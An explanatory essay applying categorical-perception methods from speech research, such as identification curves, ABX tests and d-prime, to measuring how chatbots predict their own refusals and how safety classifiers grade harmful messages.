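*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles an identification task. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with 100 requests at level 3 and 50 at each of the others. Each request came in three wordings. Four chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) first predicted whether they would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Partial refusals counted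 as refusals.

The refusal rate was 0.3% at level 3, which Gondil had called "borderline", and 57% at level 4, "likely harmful". The models' boundary was evidently higher than the level names suggested. Its sharpness is harder to determine, because the models could have refused 57% of the level 4 requests every time and the rest never, or refused each request about 57% of the time. Gondil also doesn't state whether these rates are pooled across the four models.

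The main results concern the predictions, which Gondil measured with d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic from signal detection theory. The theory separates how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily the observer says "yes". In this experiment, a hit is a refusal that the model predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that didn't happen. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

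where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. So does one with 98% hits and 50% false alarms, which is just much quicker to predict a refusal. A d′ of 0 means that the predictions carry no information.

Overall d′ ranged from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Sonnet 4. This d′ measures how well the models predicted their own refusals, not how well they separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refused at random but always predicted its refusals correctly would have a very high d′. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) instead counts a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe request as a false alarm. It found that, across 13 models, system prompts had a much larger effect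 on how readily a model refused than on its d′. On an identification curve, a change in how readily a model refuses would mostly move the crossover.

Gondil reports that self-prediction gets much worse near the boundary, but the two d′ values for GPT-5.2 aren't comparable. Its d′ fell from 1.78 on requests it refused 0–20% of the time to 0.51 on those it refused 20–40% of the time. With three wordings per request, a refusal rate between 0% and 20% has to be zero, so the first group contains no refusals and has no hit rate. Gondil's correction for extreme values sets the hit rate to 50%, for which z is 0, so d′ depends only on false alarms. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 3.6% of the requests in this group, which alone gives a d′ of about 1.8.

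Its accuracy also fell, from 96.4% to 66.0%. Some drop was inevitable, because the second group consists of requests that the model refused in one wording out of three. Always predicting "comply" for this group would be right 67% of the time, and the Claude models did better, at 75% and 78%.

The small number of wordings also undermines Gondil's claim that true ambiguity is rare, which rests on each model having at most one request with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Three observations can only give a rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, all outside that range. The one exception, a 50% rate for Sonnet 4.5, must have come from an even number of observations. If a model had decided all 300 requests by tossing a coin three times for each, no request would have fallen in that range, and about a quarter would have looked perfectly consistent.

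The results are compatible with a good deal of ambiguity. The Claude models gave mixed responses to between 32 and 38 requests each. If a model had a 57% chance of refusing each of the 50 level 4 requests every time it was asked, about 37 of them would get mixed responses. Gondil doesn't break the mixed cases down by level, so the data can't confirm or exclude this.

More runs per request would settle the question. With 20 runs, a request that a model truly refuses half the time would fall in the 40–60% band about 74% of the time. Larsen used 20 runs, and the results give Gondil's claim some support. When partial compliance was counted as either refusal or compliance, only about 5% of prompts had fewer than 16 of the 20 runs in agreement. But the prompts came from two standard collections of plainly harmful requests, and the chatbots refused most of them. Ambiguity may well be more common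 in a series written to cross the boundary in small steps.

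## Testing discrimination with ABX

Nearly all the messages at steps 7 and 9 get the label "unsafe", so the identification curve can't show whether the classifier distinguishes a wish that someone gets hurt from an open threat, but an ABX test might. In each trial, A is a message from step 7, B is a message from step 9, and X is a message from one of those two steps, to be matched with whichever of A and B comes from the same step. The experimenter first has to work out how accurate a system could be using the labels alone, because an accuracy of 70% might be more than the labels could explain or exactly what they would produce.

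### Label-predicted accuracy

Suppose a system labels A, B and X and keeps only the labels. If A and B have different labels, it picks the one whose label matches X's. If they have the same label, it guesses. Let pA be the share of messages at A's step that the classifier labels unsafe, and pB the share at B's step. X is equally likely to come from either step, and its label is independent of the other two.

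If A and B are also labelled independently of each other, the probability that their labels differ is

*m* = pA(1 − pB) + pB(1 − pA).

The rest of the time the system guesses, which contributes (1 − *m*)/2 to its accuracy.

Now suppose A is labelled unsafe and B safe. If X comes from A's step, the system is right when X is labelled unsafe, which has probability pA. If X comes from B's step, it is right when X is labelled safe, which has probability 1 − pB. The average is (1 + pA − pB)/2. When A is safe and B is unsafe, the same reasoning gives (1 − pA + pB)/2. Weighting each average by how often that case occurs gives

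pA(1 − pB)(1 + pA − pB)/2 + pB(1 − pA)(1 − pA + pB)/2 = *m*/2 + (pA − pB)²/2.

Adding the guesses makes *m* cancel:

P(correct) = 1/2 + (pA − pB)²/2.

This is the formula that Liberman's group used in 1957, cut down from three categories to two. For the work series it gives:

| Steps compared | pA | pB | Label-predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
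| 4 and 7 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| 7 and 9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.501 |

Squaring makes small differences almost disappear. The classifier misses one message in 20 at step 7 and none at step 9, a difference that raises the predicted ABX score about a tenth of a percentage point above chance.

The 0.71 for steps 4 and 6 is an average of two accuracies. When X comes from step 4, where the labels are consistent, the system is right 79% of the time. When X comes from step 6, where 30% of the labels differ from the majority, it is right 63% of the time. An experiment therefore has to draw X from both steps equally often.

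The formula holds as long as X's label is independent of A's and B's, even if those two depend on each other. If the experimenter takes both A and B from the same version, say the one about the cook's soup, their labels will tend to match. This changes *m*, but *m* cancels out of the formula.

Many moderators name a kind of harm as well as giving a verdict, and then two categories are too few. Pollack and Pisoni (1971), in *On the comparison between identification and discrimination tests in speech perception*, give a version for the three categories /b/, /d/ and /g/. It takes the difference between A and B in the share of each label, squares the differences and adds them up:

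P(correct) = 1/2 + (sum of squared differences)/4.

With two labels the two differences are equal in size, and this reduces to the earlier formula.

The extra labels can change the prediction a lot. Suppose the classifier calls 70% of the step 6 messages "harassment" and the rest "safe", and calls every step 8 message "violence". Predicting from the safe/unsafe verdicts gives an accuracy of 0.545 for this pair, while predicting from the three labels gives 0.895. An experimenter who observed 0.85 and used only the verdicts would wrongly conclude that the classifier kept a lot of information beyond its labels, although the three labels were more than enough to explain the result. The prediction should use the most detailed labels that the classifier gives.

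Pollack and Pisoni also used labels alone to predict results for two other tests. In the same–different test, the listener hears two sounds and says whether they are the same; in the other, the listener hears two pairs and says which pair's sounds are more alike. Both predictions are identical to the one for ABX, so any difference in results between the tests comes from the tasks, not the labels. ABX has a practical advantage over the same–different test, in which the listener must decide how large a difference counts. ABX needs no such cutoff, and the experimenter doesn't have to say what kind of difference to listen for.

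### Two criteria that conflict

Researchers compare observed accuracy with this prediction to test two different claims, and the same result can support one and count against the other.

Strong categorical perception requires the observed accuracy to equal the predicted accuracy. Goldstone and Hendrickson use the formula as the mathematical statement of the strongest version of the theory.

The other claim is that categories warp perception, stretching differences between items near a boundary or shrinking differences within a category. This account requires accuracy to peak at the boundary and to be higher there than the labels predict. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) lists such a peak among the standard signs of categorical perception. A listener who scores 0.95 where the labels predict 0.71 therefore fails Goldstone and Hendrickson's strongest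 version but meets one of Cacioli's requirements.

A peak isn't enough by itself, because the label prediction also peaks at the boundary. Suppose that three pairs of steps are equally far apart on the judges' scale, and compare three invented systems:

| | Steps 1 and 3 | Steps 4 and 6 | Steps 7 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-predicted | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Evenly graded system | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
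| Labels plus a weak trace | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Warped system | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The evenly graded system discriminates better than predicted everywhere and has no peak, so it fits neither claim. The warped system exceeds the prediction by 0.10 within each category and by 0.24 at the boundary.

The "labels plus a weak trace" system uses the labels when they differ, and otherwise uses a faint impression of the items that is right 60% of the time. Its peak is above the prediction even though there is no warping. The excess is smallest at the boundary (0.03, against 0.10 elsewhere) because the system rarely needs the faint impression there. Evidence for warping should therefore be an excess that is larger at the boundary than inside the categories, for pairs of equal size.

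All three systems count against the strong claim, because each performs above chance on pairs where the labels are almost no help. This comparison is more useful to an operator. If accuracy for steps 7 and 9 is well above 0.501, the classifier retains some information that distinguishes a violent wish from a threat, whether or not there is warping at the boundary.

Accuracy can't test for warping when the labels already predict perfect discrimination across the boundary. The graded classifier B from the last section labels every step 5 message safe and every step 6 message unsafe, so its label-predicted accuracy is 1.0 for any pair that crosses the boundary and 0.5 for any pair that doesn't. Accuracy can't exceed 1.0, so it can't peak above the prediction at the boundary. The strong claim is still easy to test, because any accuracy reliably above 0.5 within a category would refute it.

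### When X is an exact copy

In the speech experiments X was physically the same sound as A or B. That made sense with human listeners, who can hear one recording twice and get a slightly different impression each time. It was also plausible to treat the labels of A and X as independent. (People have to remember A while they listen to B, and may lean towards answering "B", as *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) notes, but a program that compares stored numbers has neither problem.)

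This design is useless for a deterministic classifier. If X is a copy of A, the two produce identical internal states, so the distance between them is zero. The distance from X to B is above zero if the internal states for A and B differ at all, even because of a comma. A program that picks the nearer item will then score 100% on every pair in the series, and the experimenter will learn only that the texts weren't the same.

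Comparing labels avoids the flat line but gives the wrong prediction. X now always has the label of the message it copies, so the system is right whenever A and B have different labels and guesses otherwise:

P(correct) = 1/2 + [pA(1 − pB) + pB(1 − pA)]/2.

For steps 4 and 6, the formula for copies gives 0.84 instead of 0.71. The problem is worse when A and B come from the same step. If both are step 5 messages, one about soup and one about a roof, and 30% of that step is labelled unsafe, the formula with independent labels correctly gives 0.50, because there is no difference in severity to find. The formula for copies gives 0.71, and all of that apparent discrimination arises because the classifier happens to flag some settings and not others.

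X should therefore be a different version of A or B. For example, A could be the step 4 message about the soup, B the step 6 message about the soup, and X the step 4 message about the roof. A and B need to share a setting because if B were also about the roof, X would resemble A in severity and B in subject, and the classifier might match X to B by subject instead of harm.

This design tests whether differences in severity outweigh differences in wording. X is about a roof, while A and B are about soup, so X is some distance from both. The match succeeds if the severity step X shares with A brings it closer to A than incidental wording brings it to B. This is harder than telling two texts apart, and more relevant, because a moderator needs to recognise a threat whoever it is aimed at.

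It also makes a poor result harder to interpret. Accuracy at chance could mean that the classifier does not preserve the difference between two steps, or that it does but wording has a larger effect.

### Machine ABX in speech technology

Speech engineers have used a test of this kind for more than a decade. *Evaluating speech features with the Minimal-Pair ABX task* (Schatz, Peddinti and colleagues, 2013) uses it to compare ways of turning sound into numbers for speech recognition. The program computes the distance from X to A and from X to B and picks the smaller, so it needs no training. The usual method was to train a recogniser on each set of numbers and test how well it performed. That requires a labelled corpus, and a powerful recogniser can compensate for flaws in the numbers.

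Their material was 6,839 recordings of English syllables, each a consonant and a vowel, from 20 speakers. They ran three versions of the test:

| What the program has to match | A | B | X | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme, despite a new speaker | /ba/, speaker 1 | /ga/, speaker 1 | /ba/, speaker 2 | A |
| Phoneme, despite a new neighbouring sound | /ba/, speaker 1 | /ga/, speaker 1 | /gu/, speaker 1 | B |
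| Speaker, despite a new phoneme | /ba/, speaker 1 | /ba/, speaker 2 | /ga/, speaker 1 | A |

X is never a copy of A or B. In the top row, X comes from a different speaker, which corresponds to a message with a different setting.

The speaker test (bottom row) requires matching the voice, which is treated as noise in the phoneme test (top row). Together, the two results show what a processing step keeps and what it discards. With one standard set of features, the program's error rate was 17.8% when it matched phonemes across speakers and 17.7% when it matched speakers across phonemes. Adding a filter that removes steady characteristics of a voice cut the phoneme error rate to 16.7% but raised the speaker error rate to 21.0%.

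The same reversal would help explain why a safety classifier scores at chance. A and B would be messages from the same step, one about soup and the other about a roof, and X would be a message about soup from another step. If matching by the classifier's internal state is almost perfect for settings but at chance for steps, differences in setting may be masking differences in severity. If both are at chance, the chosen distance may be a poor way to read that state.

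*fastabx* (Poli, Chemla and Dupoux, 2025) describes current software for running ABX tests on any input that can be turned into vectors. It reports that the software finishes a standard speech test in about two minutes, while an older general-purpose program took more than two hours. The experimenter specifies a test with three kinds of condition. The ON condition is the attribute that A and X share and B lacks. BY conditions are attributes that all three share, and ACROSS conditions are attributes that A and B share but X doesn't. In these terms, the test for the work series is ON step and ACROSS setting. If the messages also came in formal and slangy wordings, the experimenter could run the test BY wording, to compare formal messages only with other formal ones.

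Accuracy is the average score over all valid trials. A trial scores 1 if X is nearer to A, 0 if X is nearer to B, and 1/2 if the distances are equal. A is always the item that X should match, so the experimenter tests each pair of steps in both directions and averages the two results.

Because a tie counts as half, the label-only system from the start of this section is equivalent to machine ABX with a very crude distance, which is 0 if two messages have the same label and 1 if they don't. When A and B share a label, X is equally far from both, so the trial scores 1/2, the average score for guessing. The same software can therefore run both systems.

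For each pair of steps, the work series provides 760 trials: 20 settings for A and B, 19 other settings for X, and two steps that X can come from. The trials aren't independent, because each message appears in many of them. Schatz and colleagues had the same problem and estimated their margins of error by resampling speakers. Here the experimenter would resample the 20 settings.

### Four ways to get an answer

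"The classifier matched X to A" can mean several things, depending on which part of the classifier's output or computation does the matching.

Comparing labels shows how much someone could tell from the verdicts alone. It provides a baseline but doesn't test the strong claim, because the result must match the formula apart from small sampling effects. It's still worth running on the actual trials, because the formula gives 0.711 for steps 4 and 6, while the 760 trials give about 0.705 if each version switches only once. The two differ because X never has the same setting as A and B. The other results should be compared with the baseline from the same trials.

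Comparing scores tests whether the score the operator sees preserves differences that are lost in the label. The program matches X to whichever of A and B has the nearer score, which can depend on the scale. Suppose A scores 0.90, B scores 0.98 and X scores 0.95. As probabilities, X is 0.05 from A and 0.03 from B, so the answer is B. On the scale of *d*, the raw lead for "unsafe" over "safe", these scores are about 2.20, 3.89 and 2.94, so the answer is A. The choice of scale could decide many trials near 0 and 1, where most clear cases lie, so the experimenter should fix it before seeing the results. For within-category pairs, *d* seems preferable because probabilities squeeze very different values of *d* into a narrow range.

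Comparing internal states shows whether the model distinguishes inputs at a given layer, even if the difference doesn't affect the score. This is the direct counterpart of the speech test, but it requires access to the model's activations, which an operator who rents a moderator usually doesn't have. It also involves more choices. A recording produces a sequence of vectors, and speech researchers either average them or stretch the two sequences to align them before measuring the distance. A text produces one vector per token, and the experimenter might average them or use the last one, from which many classifiers compute the verdict. Schatz and colleagues used the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors but ignores their lengths, and they warn that the choice of distance may affect the results.

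Cacioli also measured distances between internal states, but not with ABX. He placed numbers in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged each number's internal states over four sentences, and measured the distances between the averages. This is a reasonable way to look for stretching at a boundary, because distances have no ceiling. But averaging removes the variation between sentences, which affects ABX accuracy. If the averages for two steps are one unit apart, ABX will be nearly perfect when individual messages stray from them by a tenth of a unit along the line between them, but close to chance when they stray by ten units. A larger distance between averages at the boundary therefore doesn't establish that individual messages are easier to tell apart there.

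A tester can give a language model the three messages and ask whether X is more like A or B. This shows whether the model can report the difference. Because A and B share a setting, the question needn't mention harm. This method works with a chatbot whose scores and internal states are hidden, and it is the closest to ABX tests with human listeners. But it adds a task to the one under study. A model might register a difference without being able to use it in a comparison, and a guard model trained only to output verdicts may not follow the instruction.

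Cacioli's experiment shows that this can go badly wrong even with easy material. Six language models, with between 3.8 and 9.2 billion parameters, answered questions about which of two numbers was larger. Four were right at least 99.9% of the time. The other two favoured one answer position regardless of the numbers, and scored at chance once Cacioli balanced the order. Because every model was either almost perfect or at chance, Cacioli could not compare observed with predicted accuracy. Position bias also spoiled some of the naming results. When Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a number had one digit or two, its answers averaged about 50% for each category after balancing.

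A position habit is easy to miss in ABX because a model that always answers "A" scores exactly 50% on a balanced set of trials, the same score expected from a model that can't notice any difference. The experimenter should run each trial in both orders and report how often the answer changes with the order. If the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" are available, averaging them over the two orders may recover a preference that doesn't show in its final answers. Similarly, Cacioli found that in five of the six models, the gap between the raw values for the two answers was larger on average when a pair of numbers crossed the boundary between one digit and two than when an equally spaced pair didn't, even though accuracy did not reveal this difference. The exception was Phi-3.5-mini, whose gaps were close to zero for every kind of pair.

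## Why ABX results misled speech researchers

People can also fail an ABX trial for reasons that have little to do with what they hear. Many speech researchers overlooked this when they interpreted the early results. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. When A and B belong to the same phoneme, listeners score close to chance.
2. ABX doesn't require listeners to name anything, because they can simply compare the sounds.
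3. An ABX score therefore measures what listeners hear.
4. Listeners therefore don't hear differences within a phoneme.

The scores really were low, though usually a little above chance. Gerrits (2001), in *The categorisation of speech sounds by adults and children*, notes that Liberman's group concluded that their 1957 results did not fit their own "extreme assumption", because listeners discriminated sounds better than their naming predicted. Later researchers still often cited the study as the model case of categorical perception.

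Listeners may name the sounds in an ABX test even though the task doesn't require it. Besides hearing the sounds, they have to remember A and B until X arrives, compare them with X and choose, and a failure at any of these stages lowers the score. Hary and Massaro (1982) argued that the standard results were not evidence of categorical perception, partly because limits on memory could also produce them.

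### Names outlast sounds

Gerrits describes how this could happen. The listener tries to remember both how A and B sounded and what they were called. Because the gaps between sounds are often as long as a second, the exact sounds may have faded by the time X plays. The names are easier to remember, so the listener names X and picks whichever of A and B had the same name. ABX has then turned into the naming task, which is why naming predicts the result.

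Suppose a listener hears all differences equally well, and answers correctly 95% of the time when the sounds are still fresh in memory. On the other trials the listener goes by the names. For a within-category pair, the names are always the same and don't help. For a cross-boundary pair, the listener calls one sound /p/ 5% of the time and the other 95% of the time, which gives a label-predicted accuracy of 0.905. The expected scores are:

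| Trials on which the sounds are still fresh | Within-category pair | Cross-boundary pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.928 |
| 10% | 0.545 | 0.910 |

The bottom row looks like strong categorical perception, and the top row looks almost continuous. The listener's hearing is the same in both.

Response bias can lower the score further. According to Apfelbaum and colleagues, a 2003 study found that the memory demands of ABX lead to a strong bias towards answering B, the sound heard more recently. A listener with a d′ of 2 and no bias would get 84% of trials right. If a bias towards B raises that listener's score to 99% on B trials but lowers it to 31% on A trials, the average drops to 65%, although d′ is still 2. The bias probably lowers scores mainly on within-category pairs, where listeners can't use the sounds' names to choose between A and B.

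### Signs that listeners hear the difference

Reaction times provided some of the early evidence that listeners keep more than the category of a speech sound. In *Reaction times to comparisons within and across phonetic categories*, Pisoni and Tash (1974) played listeners pairs of synthetic syllables from a series between /ba/ and /pa/, and asked them to answer "same" if both syllables had the same consonant, even if the sounds differed slightly. Listeners answered "same" faster when the two sounds were identical than when they were different versions of one consonant. If they had kept only the category, they should have answered equally fast for both kinds of pair. The small difference affected their speed even though they didn't need to notice it to answer correctly.

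In other tasks, the answers themselves revealed the difference. Apfelbaum and colleagues report that Carney, Widin and Viemeister found substantial within-category discrimination in 1977 with an oddball task, in which the listener detects a sound that differs from the others. *Grouping in object recognition* describes an even simpler test, in which the listener hears one sound per trial and says whether it is A or B, and A and B stay the same for a whole block of trials. The smallest difference in voice onset time that listeners can detect in this test is far smaller than in ABX, and it is unrelated to the category boundaries in their language. The test reduces the memory load but also lets people get used to two particular sounds, so it is good evidence of what they can hear but weaker evidence of what they use in conversation.

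Eye-tracking studies are closer to ordinary listening because participants don't have to compare sounds. A person hears a word such as *peach* while looking at a few pictures, which might include a beach, and a camera records where they look. Apfelbaum and colleagues cite such studies, along with recordings of electrical activity in the brain, as evidence that within-category detail can last until the listener responds. A /p/ with a voice onset time of 50 milliseconds counts as a better /p/ than one at 30 milliseconds, even though both are on the same side of the boundary. Keeping that detail may help listeners revise a wrong first guess when later words don't fit.

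All of this is consistent with the categories being real. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* found that brain activity reflects the phoneme and the finer detail at the same time. A listener can tell that a sound is a /b/ and also that it is a poor example of one.

### The same sounds in five tasks

Gerrits tested the influence of the task directly by giving the same listeners the same series of vowels, from /u/ to /i/, in five discrimination tasks:

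| Task | What the listener has to do | Result compared with naming |
|---|---|---|
| Two-interval forced choice (2IFC) | Hear two different sounds and decide their order | Close to the prediction |
| AX | Decide whether two sounds are the same | Better than predicted |
| AXB | Match the middle sound to the first or last | Better than predicted |
| Four-interval AX (4IAX) | Hear two pairs and find the one whose sounds differ | Better than predicted |
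| Four-interval oddity | Find the odd sound among four | Worse than predicted, and unrelated to naming |

The oddity result is especially hard to reconcile with the original argument. Listeners often failed to tell apart sounds they had named differently in the naming task. They must have been able to hear a difference to name them differently, so failing a discrimination test doesn't by itself show that someone doesn't hear the difference.

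Vowels had never been the best case for categorical perception, so Gerrits repeated two of the tasks with a series of consonants, from the Dutch word *pak* to *tak*. The 2IFC results were again closer to the naming data than the 4IAX results, which showed no overall effect of the phoneme names. But four of the 12 listeners did have a clear peak at the boundary in 4IAX when they heard the same pair repeatedly, and two did when the pairs changed from trial to trial.

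Schouten, Gerrits and van Hessen (2003), in *The end of categorical perception as we know it*, attribute this pattern to response bias. To say which of two sounds came first, a listener needs an internal standard for telling them apart, and the phoneme names are a convenient one. With a less biasing task, even the peak at the boundary disappeared. They conclude that the traditional experiment measures the bias in the discrimination task. Apfelbaum and colleagues summarize the paper as saying that 2IFC was the task with no relation to the boundary, but Schouten and colleagues report the opposite.

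The number of sounds to remember can't be the whole explanation, because 4IAX has four sounds but gives less categorical results than 2IFC, which has two. The evidence on timing is mixed. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that naming predicts discrimination better the longer people have to remember the sounds, which fits the memory account. But when Gerrits lengthened the gap between sounds from 200 to 500 milliseconds, discrimination generally improved, and it became more categorical only in 4IAX. Half a second may be too short for people to forget much.

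Colours offer a cleaner test of memory's role because people can see two colours at once. Apfelbaum and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Roberson and others in which accuracy was flat across the series when the colours appeared together, with no peak at the boundary between colour names. Goldstone and Hendrickson describe a related result, in which people distinguished two colours faster if the colours had different names. This advantage disappeared when people did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial one. We would expect this if people were silently naming the colours as they compared them.

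Gerrits's five tasks did not include ABX, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the classic ABX result came from memory, bias or naming. But it does show that the relation between naming and discrimination depends heavily on the task, which undermines the claim that discrimination scores measure hearing directly. Gerrits and Schouten (2004) reported this work in *Categorical perception depends on the discrimination task*.

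### What the defenders keep

McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, goes further and calls the effect an "artifact of task demands". On this view, the brain encodes sound largely continuously, and listeners keep the fine detail because it makes them more flexible. McMurray concludes that 50 years of research has ruled out the strongest forms of categorical perception and produced little strong evidence for any form.

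The evidence against the strong claim that people discriminate only as well as their labels allow is convincing, but whether categories affect perception at all is less settled. In a 2009 discussion on the neuroscience blog Talking Brains, Rajeev Raizada reported that the discrimination peak at the boundary between /ba/ and /da/ looked almost the same in d′ as in percent correct. He concluded that listeners were more sensitive there, not just more willing to answer "different". But d′ corrects only for that willingness. Listeners who silently named the sounds and compared the names would also have a higher d′ at the boundary, so the result doesn't rule out this explanation.

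Training experiments provide better evidence because the experimenter can create a category and see what changes. Goldstone and Hendrickson describe one in which people learned to sort 16 squares by either brightness or size, each of which had four levels. They then judged whether two squares were identical. People who had sorted by brightness became better at noticing differences in brightness than people who had sorted by size or had no training. The improvement was greatest at the boundary between the two trained categories.

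Silent naming could explain the extra gain at the boundary, but it can't easily explain why people also improved on pairs within a category, where both squares had the same name. Practice seems to have drawn their attention to brightness in general. This is a real effect of categories, but it made differences within a category easier to notice, whereas strong categorical perception would erase them. In other experiments, by contrast, people who learned to sort drawings that resembled biological cells mostly got worse at distinguishing drawings within a category.

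de Leeuw, Andrews and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Categorization on Perceptual Judgment are Robust across Different Assessment Tasks*, measured such learned effects with similarity ratings, same–different judgements and a matching task in which X comes first. As the title indicates, the effects did not depend on a single task. These were newly learned visual categories, so the finding doesn't rescue the claim about consonants, but it does make it hard to dismiss every effect of categories as a product of ABX.

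A peak in discrimination can also occur without any influence from the listener's categories. Goldstone and Hendrickson note that four-month-old infants are already more sensitive to some acoustic differences in the same regions of a series where adults are more sensitive. Some phoneme boundaries may have developed where human hearing was already sharp. Learning also matters, since speakers of different languages find different contrasts easy, but a peak alone doesn't show whether the sensitivity or the category came first.

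### When a classifier fails ABX

A similar mistake is easy to make with a classifier. Suppose machine ABX performs at chance on step 7 of the work series (the wish that someone gets hurt) and step 9 (the open threat). The program keeps A in memory while it processes B, but its result depends on how it compares the messages, perhaps by the cosine distance between averaged internal states. The classifier may separate wishes from threats along a direction that contributes very little to that distance.

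Experimenters can address this problem as Gerrits did, by keeping the items the same and changing the comparison. If accuracy rises well above chance with another distance measure, the first result was at least partly due to how the program compared the messages. Trying many comparisons will sometimes produce a high score by luck, so experimenters should choose the best one on some of the 20 settings and confirm it on the rest.

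If the system reliably succeeds in one well-controlled comparison, that is enough to show that it retained some difference between the steps. If it fails, it may still have retained a difference that this comparison didn't detect. Failures in several very different comparisons make it more likely that the difference was lost, but they don't prove it.

### Rating scales instead of comparisons

Apfelbaum and colleagues recommend a visual analogue scale, a line between "b" and "p" on which listeners rate each sound. Listeners mark one sound at a time, so they don't have to remember A and can't favour B. Repeated marks also show whether a listener's responses are graded or just noisy.

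Bidelman, Bernard and Skubic (2025), in *Hearing in categories and speech perception at the "cocktail party"*, tested 21 people with both forced choice and a visual analogue scale. The sounds came from two five-step series, /u/ to /a/ and /da/ to /ga/, and people heard each sound 15 times per task. With forced choice, the naming curve was steeper for consonants than for vowels, which is the traditional result, but on the scale the slopes didn't differ. At least part of the classic contrast may therefore depend on how people have to respond.

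People also differed widely in how they used the scale. Bidelman and colleagues tested whether each person's marks formed two clusters, as they would if the person mostly clicked near the ends of the line. On this basis, they classed 14 people as discrete listeners and the other seven as continuous. Defenders of categorical perception can fairly point out that two thirds of the group gave mostly two-way answers even when free to do otherwise. But the split is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to pick a cutoff on a continuous measure of clustering.

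The researchers had expected discrete listeners to cope better with background talkers, since categories might help speech stand out from noise. Instead, continuous listeners improved more than discrete listeners when the background speech was played backwards, which makes it less distracting. The evidence for this is weak because the groups were small, they also differed when there were no background talkers, and scores on a standard test of hearing speech in noise were not significantly related to how people categorized sounds.

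The study also does not settle how far noisy responses explain shallow naming curves. Bidelman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the forced-choice slope and the variability of marks on the scale (*r* = 0.06), but with only 21 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5.

A rating scale can miss differences that listeners hear, too. Someone who hears a sound as a weak /b/ may still click at the far end of the scale out of habit, so clustered marks don't prove that the detail is gone. The scale also measures only the quality written at its ends. Two /b/s from different speakers could get the same mark even though anyone can hear that the voices differ, and detecting that difference would still require a test such as ABX.

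## Differences that labels hide and scores may keep

A classifier scores every message before labeling it, and this score serves as a rating scale. It gives the label "unsafe" to both a wish that someone gets hurt (step 7 of the work series) and an open threat (step 9), but their scores may differ. If the scores are the same too, the internal states from which the classifier computes them may still differ.

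### Label, score and internal state

"The classifier can't see the difference" could therefore mean any of these:

| Where the difference is missing | Example with steps 7 and 9 | What an operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The label | Scores are around 0.90 for wishes and 0.98 for threats | Sort by score or move the threshold |
| The label and the score | Both score around 0.98, but their internal states differ consistently | Train a new output on the internal state |
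| The label, the score and the internal state | No consistent difference anywhere | Retrain or replace the model |

Information only moves one way through these stages. If two messages produce the same internal state at some layer, everything that the classifier computes from that state is the same too, including the score and the label. A difference lost at one stage can't return later, but a difference that is present early may never affect the score. (This applies to the whole state, meaning the vectors for all the tokens. If an experimenter saves only the last token's vector from a middle layer, later layers can still draw on the others.)

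Two different texts almost never produce exactly the same internal state, so the distinction between wishes and threats has to count as missing from the classifier's internal states if no difference between the two is consistent across texts about soup, roofs and sales reports.

ABX accuracy can still rise from one stage to the next. If differences in setting mask severity when the program compares internal states, but the score depends only on severity, machine ABX will be more accurate on scores than on internal states. Accuracy rises because the score leaves out setting, not because the classifier has recovered lost information.

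### ABX on labels alone is circular

ABX run on labels gives chance accuracy within a category and peak accuracy at the boundary. Any classifier would produce this pattern, because ABX on labels can only reproduce the accuracy that the labels predict, so the pattern is not evidence of categorical perception.

The same method could make a bathroom scale appear to have categorical perception. If the experimenter replaces every reading with "over 70 kilos" or "under 70 kilos", 75 and 95 kilos get the same label, even though the scale measured the difference between them.

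So a chance result on labels is not evidence that a classifier treats a wish and a threat alike. To detect differences within a category, the experimenter has to use the scores or values the classifier computes before them.

### What training on two labels rewards

Most guard models learn from examples marked "safe" or "unsafe". Training usually minimizes a loss of −ln(score) for an unsafe example and −ln(1 − score) for a safe one. The loss for an unsafe example falls as the score approaches 1, however mild or severe the example is.

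Three invented classifiers score the nine messages about a cook's soup. With a threshold of 0.5, all three label steps 1 to 5 "safe" and steps 6 to 9 "unsafe".

| Score | Step 6: hopes they lose their job | Step 7: hopes they get hurt | Step 8: hints at hurting them | Step 9: open threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Scrambled | 0.985 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Compressed | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.99 |

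An operator who wants to allow step 6 can raise the graded classifier's threshold to 0.7. With the scrambled classifier, any threshold high enough to allow step 6 also allows the open threat.

The graded classifier is the most useful of the three, but its average loss on these messages is about 0.24, compared with 0.02 for the scrambled one. Training on the two labels would push its scores higher for all four messages. The scrambled and compressed classifiers have the same loss because they give the same four scores in a different order. Training therefore does not favour the compressed classifier over the scrambled one, although the compressed classifier's scores are in perfect order and a threshold of 0.975 would release only step 6.

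Scores close to 1 are therefore weak evidence that information about severity has been lost. The scores may differ too little to compare easily but still be in the right order of severity.

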